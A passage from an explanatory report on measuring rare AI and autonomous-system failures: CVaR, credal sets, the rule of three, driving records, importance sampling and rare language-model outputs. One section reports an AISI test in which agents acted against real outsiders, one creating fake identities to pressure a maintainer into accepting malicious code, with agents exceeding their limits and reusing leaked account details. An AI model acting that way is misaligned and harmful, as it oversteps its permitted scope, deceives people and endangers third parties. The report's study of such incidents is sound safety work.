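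The experiment also helps test the reply about severity. The penalty for a crash was only 8 points, while the reward for reaching the goal was 40. If the penalty had been more than about 32 points, the detour would have had the higher expected reward, so a larger severity would have been enough for an agent that knew the probabilities. It would not have helped an agent that estimated the probability of a crash at 0. Using a credal set changed that agent's choice, but using CVaR alone did not.

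The credal agent needed good data about the detour, where each cell had 1,000 observations without a crash. With only a few observations, the detour would have looked dangerous too.

In a simulated clinic, a system sends patients home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one incurs a loss of 8. Only about six of the 120 septic patients in the training data had unusual symptoms. The credal method reduced CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the mean loss from 1.63 to 1.97, compared with minimising expected loss under a single fitted model. Using the same decision rule without credal sets also reduced CVaR, but with roughly three times the mean loss, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. When the training data included 30 of the unusual cases, the single model's CVaR fell to 7.4 and the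 credal method's advantage shrank to about 0.9.

Löhr and colleagues trained networks on images of tissue (PathMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST), then tested them on increasingly corrupted images. On both datasets, the credal method had a CVaR equal to or lower than that of two methods that train directly on CVaR. Its advantage grew with the corruption, while its mean loss was only slightly higher on clean images. The loss measured the quality of the predicted probabilities, not harm to patients. The gains were smaller with a bounded loss, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

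They also tested whether the credal sets could identify unfamiliar images, using networks trained on the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.931 for images from the similar CIFAR-100 set, and the best rival scored 0.918. They caution that the method depends on the quality of the network's internal representation, and leave open whether it can offer formal guarantees.

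### Costs in data and performance

The average makes use of every case, whereas CVaR depends mainly on the worst ones. For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) proves a bound on the estimation error in which the number of cases n appears only as q × n. In that bound, a million cases at q = 0.01% therefore count for only as much as 100 cases at q = 100%. CVaR is even harder to estimate when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. Halving the bound in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) takes four times as much data if the variance is finite, and more than that if it is infinite.

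Training also takes longer. For convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, Levy and colleagues show that reaching a given accuracy takes on the order of 1/q times as many computations as minimising the average, or about 10,000 times as many at q = 0.01%. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so these results are only a rough guide for them.

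Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, reduce the need for extreme cases by fitting a standard curve to all losses above a moderate threshold and extrapolating to the worst ones. In their tests on hedging, in which a trader makes offsetting trades to limit losses, systems trained this way lost less in extreme market scenarios than systems trained on ordinary CVaR estimates. The method assumes that the tail has a particular shape. Engineers also have to set the threshold high enough to exclude losses that don't fit the curve, but low enough to leave sufficient losses to fit. The method could not help with system 2, which never causes harm between 0 and 10,000. It is more promising for a car if near misses have graded losses that indicate how likely a collision is.

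CVaR can also be inconsistent when a system makes a series of decisions. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan that has an unacceptable CVaR at the start but an acceptable one after the first step, whatever happens in that step. Applying the measure step by step removes the inconsistency but makes the result harder to interpret.

The main drawback of distributionally robust optimisation is weaker performance. The National Academies warn that a single model designed for a range of distributions may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, and suggest combining several models or switching between them. With credal sets, the drop in performance depends on α. In the clinic, the credal method reduced CVaR by about a third and raised the mean cost by about a fifth. As α approaches 0, the set grows to include every distribution, and an image classifier ends up giving all classes the same probability.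 Löhr and colleagues found that such predictions score well on CVaR, despite a much higher mean loss.

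## What counting failures can and cannot tell

Averages, CVaR and credal sets all need data about how often a system fails. The most direct way to get it is to run the system many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but measuring how often rare ones happen takes millions of trials, and measuring how much harm they do usually takes far more.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives

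e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. Engineers therefore need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, and about 3 billion for the rate of one in a billion that the National Academies give for critical subsystems.

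The 95% means that the test wrongly clears a system above the limit at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular system is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

The test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails on average once in 2 million trials has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. At a rate of one in 10 million, the chance is 74%. If one failure occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the engineers need about 4.7 million trials in total with no second failure.

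Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, where they trained five software agents to keep a simulated human body standing. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt to stay upright. A random test of 300,000 episodes, more than were used in training, would still have a 6.5% chance of showing no falls by that agent. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 330,000 episodes.

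In their appendix, Uesato and colleagues mistakenly state that the chance of seeing no failures in 2/p trials is more than 50%. The formula gives e^(−2), or about 13.5%. The chance exceeds 50% only with fewer than about 0.69/p trials, which is 76,000 episodes for the median agent rather than 220,000. The warning still applies to many real tests because, as they note, developers often spend much less time on evaluation than on training.

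Records without failures are also of little use for choosing between systems. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of an agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 had never fallen, so the count could not be used to rank those 36. They then ran 160,000 episodes for each version, which took 231 days of processor time, and two versions still had no falls. They assumed a rate of one in 160,000 for those two instead of 0, but the rule of three allows a rate as high as one in 53,000.

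### The error of an estimated rate

An upper bound may be enough to approve a system, but calculating expected risk requires an estimate of the rate itself. In n trials the average number of failures is np, and its standard deviation is about √(np) when p is small. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative standard error:

√(np) / (np) = 1/√(np)

The precision therefore depends on the number of failures, however many trials that takes. With 100 failures, the standard error is 10% of the rate, and a 95% interval extends about 20% either way. At a rate of one in a million, collecting 100 failures takes about 100 million trials, and halving the standard error takes about 400 million.

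The reference measurements by Uesato and colleagues fit this formula. They ran 20 million episodes per agent so that two standard errors would be at most 20% of the failure rate. The most reliable of their five agents fell once in 180,000 episodes, or about 111 times in 20 million, so two standard errors were 19% of its rate. A rough estimate needs far fewer episodes. After 510,000 episodes of random testing, the estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, though the median agent would fall only four or five times in that many episodes.

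Both the rule of three and the error formula assume independent trials. A camera that films one pedestrian for ten seconds may produce 300 images, but a detector that misses the pedestrian in one image will probably miss them in the next. Engineers who count those images as 300 trials will think their estimate is much more precise than it is. They should count each encounter as one trial instead, though failures in different encounters may still share a cause, such as fog.

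### Severe failures

Suppose that a system fails once in a million trials and that one failure in 100 does severe harm. Severe failures then occur once in 100 million trials, so each required number of trials is 100 times larger than it is for failures overall.

| Goal | Trials for all failures | Trials for severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound at the true rate, if none occur | 3 million | 300 million |
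| Estimate with a standard error of 10% | 100 million | 10 billion |

By the time engineers have seen 100 severe failures, they have seen about 10,000 failures altogether and know the overall failure rate to within about 1%. How much worse they know the expected loss depends on how unequal the severities are. If S is the loss from one failure, then

relative standard error of the expected loss = √(E[S²]) / (E[S] × √F)

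where F is the expected number of failures. If every failure does the same harm, the first part of the fraction equals 1, and the loss is exactly as hard to estimate as the failure rate.

Suppose instead that 99% of failures cause a loss of 1 unit each and the other 1% cause a loss of 10,000 units each. The average loss per failure is about 101 units, and √(E[S²]) is about 1,000, so the relative error of the estimated loss is about ten times that of the failure rate. After 100 million trials and 100 failures, the engineers know the failure rate to within about 10%, but the standard error of the loss is about as large as the loss itself. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 failures was severe, and the engineers will then estimate the loss per failure at 1 unit, about a hundredth of its true value. If two were severe, their estimate will be about twice the true value.

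### Hoeffding's bound when losses can be huge

The usual guarantee that an average over a sample is close to the true average comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It holds for any independent losses between 0 and a maximum a. As the appendix by Uesato and colleagues sets out, the true expected risk exceeds the sample average by less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of trials is at least

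n = a² × ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With the 0-1 loss, a is 1, and guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 trials, which is practical for an image classifier. But n grows with the square of a. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. On that scale a is 100 million, and the guarantee takes 10¹⁶ times as many trips as it would if the harm of a crash only equalled the benefit of an ordinary trip.

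Much of that factor comes from the inequality itself. Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of the losses, so it has to hold even for a system that incurs the maximum loss half of the time. Losses from rare disasters vary much less. System 2 from the earlier example does 10,000 units of harm with probability one in a million, so its expected risk is 0.01. Estimating that risk to within 10% requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ trials under Hoeffding's bound. The standard deviation of the harm per trial is only 10 units, and a normal approximation using this value requires about 270 million.

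The smaller number is correct, but engineers can't calculate it without knowing the probability of the disaster. If they estimate the standard deviation from a sample without disasters, they get 0, and the formula then implies that the estimate is perfectly precise.

For a clean record, the rule of three gives a more useful guarantee. If a disaster causes a loss of a units and none has occurred in n trials, the expected loss from disasters is at most 3a/n with 95% confidence. This bound grows with a instead of a². The imaginary car company would need 300 million clean miles to show with 95% confidence that the expected loss from accidents is less than the value of the driving. Uesato and colleagues say that it must drive at least 100 million miles, but a clean record of exactly that length would give only 63% confidence.

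Both bounds also require engineers to know the largest possible loss. If a crash can cause ten times the loss they assumed, the bound on the expected loss is ten times too low, and more failure-free trials won't reveal the mistake. Uesato and colleagues conclude that any method relying only on random sampling will have similar trouble with rare disasters, and they propose a directed search for failures instead.

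### Driving records

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads then saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die over that distance.

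Fleets have grown since then, and researchers can now use their records to answer questions about the less severe outcomes. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo published a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. It covers trips without a human driver through January 2025. The human benchmarks come from police-reported crashes in the same places and on the same types of road.

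Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%).

Kusano and colleagues chose these outcomes partly because 56.7 million miles were enough to test them statistically, but that distance is too short to test deaths alone. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 54% chance of recording none. Recording no deaths would only show that the fleet's death rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for cars that drive in a few cities, and a local benchmark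 would need its own count of deaths.

This gap is a problem for a risk-weighted loss. If a death counts 1,000 times as much as a minor injury, deaths may account for much of the expected loss, yet the record contains the least information about them. The reduction in injury crashes makes a reduction in deaths plausible, since many fatal crashes start in the same way as less serious ones, but the size of the reduction in deaths is still an inference.

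### Near misses

Engineers who see too few accidents can count near misses instead, such as a hard stop a metre from a pedestrian. Near misses are far more frequent than collisions, so their rate has a smaller relative error. To estimate the rate of harm, engineers have to multiply the near-miss rate by the share of such events that end in harm. If they know the near-miss rate to within 1% but estimated the share from four collisions, their estimate of the harm rate has an error of about 50%.

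The share can also differ widely between kinds of work. In *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches*, Paiva and Tewari (2022) of ExxonMobil built a simulated industrial site to test methods for predicting accidents. They graded accidents on an existing scale of six "Hurt" levels, where level 0 is a near miss, level 1 a minor injury needing only first aid, level 4 a death and level 5 several deaths. Area A of the site represents routine activities such as walking, and area F represents work such as lifting heavy equipment by crane. They simulated a year 100 times and got these median counts:

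| Incidents in a simulated year | Area A | Area F |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (near miss) | 70 | 11 |
| Level 1 (first aid) | 49 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Level 4 (one death) | 0 | 1 |
| Level 5 (several deaths) | 0 | 0 |

A manager who ranked the two areas by near misses would send inspectors to area A, where accidents never kill anyone in this simulation. Paiva and Tewari make clear that the parameters are invented, but real sites also combine frequent minor hazards with rare deadly ones.

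Their remedy is to record both the actual severity of each incident and its potential severity under less favourable circumstances. A dropped crane load that lands a metre from a worker has an actual severity level of 0 and a potential level of 4. In a companion paper, *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, Tewari and Paiva (2022) argue that near misses differ from other accidents only in their outcome. Near misses with a recorded potential severity can therefore help estimate how severe future accidents will be.

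This extracts more information from each event, but that information is a person's judgement of what might have happened. The simulator can't test the accuracy of these judgements, because it draws the potential severities from the same distribution as the actual ones. On a real site, people may overestimate the danger if they have just watched a load fall, or underestimate it if they have seen it happen many times.

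### Missing reports and changing systems

A count includes only recorded events. Paiva and Tewari assume that every accident and near miss on their simulated site is recorded, which is optimistic for near misses because nobody needs medical treatment after one. If workers report half of all near misses, the estimated rate is half the true rate, and collecting more data doesn't correct the error. A campaign to encourage reporting can raise the estimated rate even as the site becomes safer.

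Paiva and Tewari point out that inspections can be biased too, because safety inspectors may look for bad behaviour and so record too much of it. They also criticise grading severity by the medical treatment a victim received, because this tends to overlook minor injuries.

Crash records for driverless cars are more complete than those for human drivers, and this difference distorts comparisons more than the gaps in either record do. Companies record nearly every contact that a driverless car has with another object, whereas human drivers often settle a scraped bumper without calling the police. A direct comparison of all crashes would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are. Comparing only severe crashes reduces this bias, because few of them go unreported, but there are fewer to count.

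The system may also change during the count. The rule of three applies to one system with one failure rate, but developers update their software many times in the months it takes to collect millions of miles. They can pool the miles only if they assume that no update made the car more dangerous. Experiments by Uesato and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, because the failure rate of an agent trained to stand sometimes rose as training continued, so the last version was not the most reliable. Falls were so rare in random training episodes that the training algorithm had little information about how to prevent them.

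If developers restart the count after each update and update the car every 10 million miles, they can never show that its failure rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles. In practice they have to argue that most of the old evidence still applies, for example because an update changed only the route planner. This argument may be sound, but it relies on knowledge of the software rather than on the count.

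People's habits also change over time. In the model by Paiva and Tewari, workers take more care after an inspector corrects them, then gradually become careless again. In one illustration, the share of tasks that workers do unsafely rises from 28% to 63% without inspections. An average over the whole period would be too high for the beginning and too low for the end.

Paiva and Tewari consider it irresponsible to compare two safety programmes by experiment, because this could expose workers to the greater danger of the worse programme. They also consider it impractical, because accidents are so rare that a clear result would take far too long. A company's past records can't replace an experiment, since they cover only one course of events, in which luck may have mattered more than the programme. They therefore used a simulator that can run the same year 100 times.

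### Where severity scores come from

To calculate expected loss, Paiva and Tewari assign the six Hurt levels losses of 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Tewari and Paiva use the same numbers. In both papers, they call the values "rather arbitrary" and defend only the general idea that each level is much worse than the one below. They also mention earlier work on construction safety that uses a similarly steep scale. They don't derive the numbers from medical costs, compensation payments or a survey of workers in either paper.

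The numbers nevertheless imply definite moral judgements. On this scale, one death is as bad as 1,000 injuries that need first aid, and an accident with several deaths is as bad as ten accidents with one death each, whether it kills two people or fifty. Someone who thinks every death matters equally would need a scale based on the number of victims instead. Near misses have a loss of 0, so they matter to the expected loss only as evidence about future accidents.

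With this scale, the rarest events dominate the result. The published parameters give an expected loss of about 13.5 units a day in area F, against 1.4 in area A. Two thirds of the loss in area F comes from accidents with several deaths, which happen about once every three years. A manager using the median yearly counts in the table would calculate a loss of 1,321 units for area F, but the true expected loss is about 4,900 a year. If each level were only three times as bad as the one below, area A would have the higher expected loss.

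Counting more accidents can eventually correct the estimated frequency of deadly ones, but it cannot determine whether a death should count as 1,000 or 100,000. That number has to come from a decision about values, or from a measure such as money, as Majumdar and Pavone propose. Tewari and Paiva combine accident reports with inspections and prior knowledge in one statistical model, which makes the estimated distribution of severities less dependent on a few accidents but does not change the losses that multiply those probabilities.

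### Ten failures in 122 tests of AI agents

Counts of failures by AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, are still small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an unusually detailed count in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated computer network. In 10 of them, the agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

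In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. That interval doesn't reliably describe the failure rate of a single system, because the runs were not independent and AISI tested seven models. Nine of the ten failures involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

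| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 14% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |

The 8% figure is thus an average over the mix of models that AISI happened to run. It would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5. The intervals are also too narrow, because a failure in one run could make a failure in another more likely. One agent left messages and account details on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

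The test conditions matter as much. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it exceeded its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

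The frequency depends strongly on the starting point, as became clear in October. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the agent's record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Every replay started when an attack was already close, so these figures don't estimate how often the models attack anyone.

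A larger archive would reduce the random error but not this dependence. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has scanned around 40,000 records of earlier evaluations. A failure rate across all of them would be precise, but it would describe a mixture of tests and models that no user will encounter.

Even the number of failures depends on what counts as one failure. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs, and most were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. The count could therefore be 19 actions, 10 runs or a few separate incidents, and each would give a different failure rate.

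None of these counts measures harm. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and AISI (2026) repeated in October that the incident had caused none. In Srivastava's chain, the runs give an estimate of P(F | K), the probability of a failure under these test conditions. The evidence on P(H | F, K), the probability that a failure leads to harm, is ten failures with no harmful outcomes. The exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 26%, so the data are compatible with harm in one in four such failures. The data contain no observations of how severe that harm would be.

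Some of these failures were near misses that did no harm for different reasons. According to AISI, human vigilance, not a technical barrier, narrowly prevented harm in several cases. iTnews describes an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol that failed only because its server used a non-standard network port. Assigning a potential severity to either kind of event would require judging what a less careful volunteer would have accepted, or what the attack would have reached through the right port.

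## Finding rare failures by simulation and directed search

Estimating the rate of rare failures by counting them takes many trials, because most trials only show the system working. With a simulator, engineers can concentrate on situations in which failures are likely, then adjust the estimate to account for that selection. This can reduce the number of trials needed by a factor of hundreds or even thousands. However, the estimate may be far too low if the engineers overlook a kind of failure or the simulator is inaccurate.

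### Importance sampling

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians only in dense fog. Dense fog is present in 0.1% of encounters, and the detector fails in 1% of those, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. Estimating this rate by counting failures, with a relative standard error of 10%, requires about 100 failures and therefore about 10 million encounters.

In importance sampling, the engineers first choose a distribution in which failures are common. Here they might simulate fog in half of all encounters. They then weight each situation by its true probability divided by its sampling probability. A foggy encounter has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and a clear one 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. Finally, they run the simulation, add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of trials.

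Among 20,000 simulated encounters, about 10,000 are foggy and about 100 of those end in failure. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. Its standard error is again 10%, but the engineers needed 500 times fewer trials. In general, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × F(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the true probability of situation x, q(x) is its probability in the simulation, and F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as every situation that can lead to failure has some chance of being in the sample.

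Replacing F(x) with the property loss turns this into an estimate of expected risk. If the loss depends only on the situation, the ideal q(x) is proportional to p(x) times the loss. Every trial would then give the same weighted loss, so one trial would be enough. However, engineers could construct this distribution only if they already knew where the failures were.

The best sampling distribution also depends on severity. In the earlier example, where 1% of failures did almost all the harm, a sampler that made every failure more common by the same factor would still produce 99 mild failures for each severe one. The experiments described below estimate the probability of failure without accounting for severity, so their efficiency gains may not carry over to estimating expected harm.

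### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

In an early application to learned agents, Uesato and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting situation. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. This works if the weaker, earlier versions fail in similar situations to the finished ones. Errors in the predicted overall failure rate don't affect the sampling, which depends only on the relative risk of different situations.

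The method draws a starting situation from the true distribution and looks up its predicted failure probability f. It then runs the agent with probability √f, and otherwise draws another situation. The square root gives the smallest error when the outcome also depends on chance during the run. Once drawn, a situation with a 1% risk is therefore only ten times as likely to be run as one with a 0.01% risk, although its risk is 100 times higher.

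Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on the simulated human body from the earlier falling experiments. The table gives the number of episodes for a typical agent.

| Task and goal | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Body: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
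| Car: estimate the rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Body: estimate the rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings for finding one failure are medians over five agents, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the other two columns. The saving in time was smaller because training the predictor also took time. For the simulated body, finding a fall took an average of 77 hours by random testing and 76 minutes with the predictor, including 70 minutes of training.

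Directed sampling saved much less over random testing when estimating the failure rate than when finding one failure. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to account for every kind. Uesato and colleagues conclude that their sampler did cover every kind, since its estimates would otherwise have varied wildly. They could check this against millions of random episodes, but developers of a real car won't have such a reference.

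They also tried restarting the agent from situations in which it had failed during training. This was often faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five body agents. That agent had learned to handle those situations but still fell in others.

### A guarantee for neural networks

Engineers who know a model's internal structure can calculate where it fails. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does this for models whose inputs follow a normal distribution and whose failures are outputs above a threshold.

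For example, suppose a model has a single input with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it fails when the input is above 4. This happens about 3.2 times in 100,000, so a plain count needs about 3.2 million trials for a standard error of 10%. If engineers instead draw inputs from a normal distribution centred on 4, the most probable failing input, half of the trials fail and about 450 trials give the same standard error.

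If the model also fails when the input is below −4, the failure rate doubles. The sampler centred on 4 produces such an input less than once in 10¹⁵ trials, so in practice its estimate will be half the true rate. If such an input did appear, its weight would be more than 20 billion and the estimate would be far too high.

Bai and colleagues therefore search for every such centre, which they call a dominating point. Their algorithm finds the most probable failing input, excludes the region that this point covers, and repeats the search on what remains until there are no failing inputs left. The sampler then draws from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point.

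They prove that, as the threshold rises, the number of trials needed for a given relative accuracy grows at most polynomially. With plain sampling it grows exponentially. The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions, that the model is piecewise linear (made up of flat pieces, as many neural networks are), and that the algorithm has found all the dominating points.

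The theorem also assumes that the output can exceed any threshold. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, has a highest possible output because each tree stores only finitely many values. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover forests, and the evidence for using the method on them is experimental.

In the most realistic experiment, Bai and colleagues classified telescope recordings described by ten numbers and estimated how often random noise would change the classification. The algorithm found 53 dominating points for a forest of ten trees and 217 for a neural network with only 40 hidden units. Both sets of estimates had narrow confidence intervals. But a car's vision network is much larger, and street scenes don't follow a normal distribution, so the same guarantee would be hard to obtain there.

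### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate such probabilities in small language models with one to four layers. They fed each model random text of a specified kind, such as computer code, and estimated how often it would output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for random testing to find most of these tokens even once. To obtain reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text.

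Two of their methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the token. Two others extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This can turn 65,536 real activations into over 4 billion artificial ones.

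Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by QLD, but the scoring favoured methods that often returned 0. The score is r − ln(r) − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate, and lower is better. A tenfold underestimate scores 6.7, a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4, and an estimate of 0 gives an infinite score. To avoid infinite scores, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

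*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a score that stays finite at 0 and needs no such adjustment. Parulekar and Liu found that the importance samplers often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high.

They also proposed a splitting method, which treats a one-in-a-million event as, for example, six successive steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with many activations and keeps those closest to producing the token. It then copies and slightly changes the survivors, repeats the selection, and multiplies the fractions that survived each round.

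When underestimates and overestimates are about equally harmful, splitting beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. QLD could do better when underestimates are much more harmful, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks. They trace some of the worst underestimates from splitting to a poor assumption about how often extreme activations occur.

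The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of nearly 50%. The tests also involve single tokens, whereas harmful answers are usually much longer.

### Forecasts from small test sets

If a model answers a billion queries a day and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such risks from tests with a few hundred queries. They measure the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the behaviour never occurs in the test.

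Jones and colleagues extrapolate the probability for the riskiest query. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and they assume that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably.

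They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and the versions of those models from before safety training. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

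The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts also rely on the test queries coming from the same distribution as those in deployment.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a query. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

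To avoid sampling so many answers, they draw from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the reference for each harmful request was only 10,000 answers, which would include about one harmful answer if the probability were one in 10,000. The comparison is therefore a weak test of accuracy at that level or below.

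### Failures that the sampler misses

Suppose the pedestrian detector can also fail when the sun is low. Low sun, like fog, is present in 0.1% of encounters and causes a miss in 1% of those, so the true failure rate from both is two in 100,000. The engineers have thought only of fog, and low sun appears in one in 100,000 of their simulated encounters.

A run of 20,000 trials has a 99.8% chance of including no failures caused by low sun. The estimated failure rate will then be about one in 100,000, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 10%. If such a failure does occur, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 250 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the sample contains many failures.

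A common precaution is to draw some trials from the true distribution. If 10% of the trials do, no weight can exceed 10, so a single failure can't distort the estimate as badly. But 20,000 trials still have a 98% chance of containing no failures caused by low sun. Angell and colleagues mix the original language model into the altered one for each token, so any answer the original could give remains possible. The limit on the weight is then much looser, because the limit multiplies with every token.

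Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain random tests alongside the directed ones and using the estimate from the plain tests if they produce several failures. Plain tests can also put an upper bound on the rate of failures nobody has thought of. By the rule of three, 300,000 random encounters without a failure outside fog would show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in 100,000 encounters. That is 15 times as many trials as the engineers needed to measure the failures in fog. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of trials needed to measure known kinds of failure, but ruling out unknown kinds can take as many trials as before, unless engineers can prove that there are none.

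### Searches that don't give a frequency

Developers often look for failures without estimating their probability. In red-teaming, for example, people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. The number of attempts until the first success is a poor guide to how often the failure occurs in normal use. Uesato and colleagues' search typically found a fall after 33 episodes, but the agent fell only once in 110,000 random episodes. Using one in 33 as the failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of more than 3,000.

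Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the ratio of the true probability to the search probability is known for each input. This ratio may be available when a program generates inputs at random. But when a human tester writes a prompt, nobody knows how likely the tester was to write it or how likely a user is to write it. The prompt proves that the failure is possible and can help developers improve the model, but it doesn't give the probability needed to calculate expected risk.

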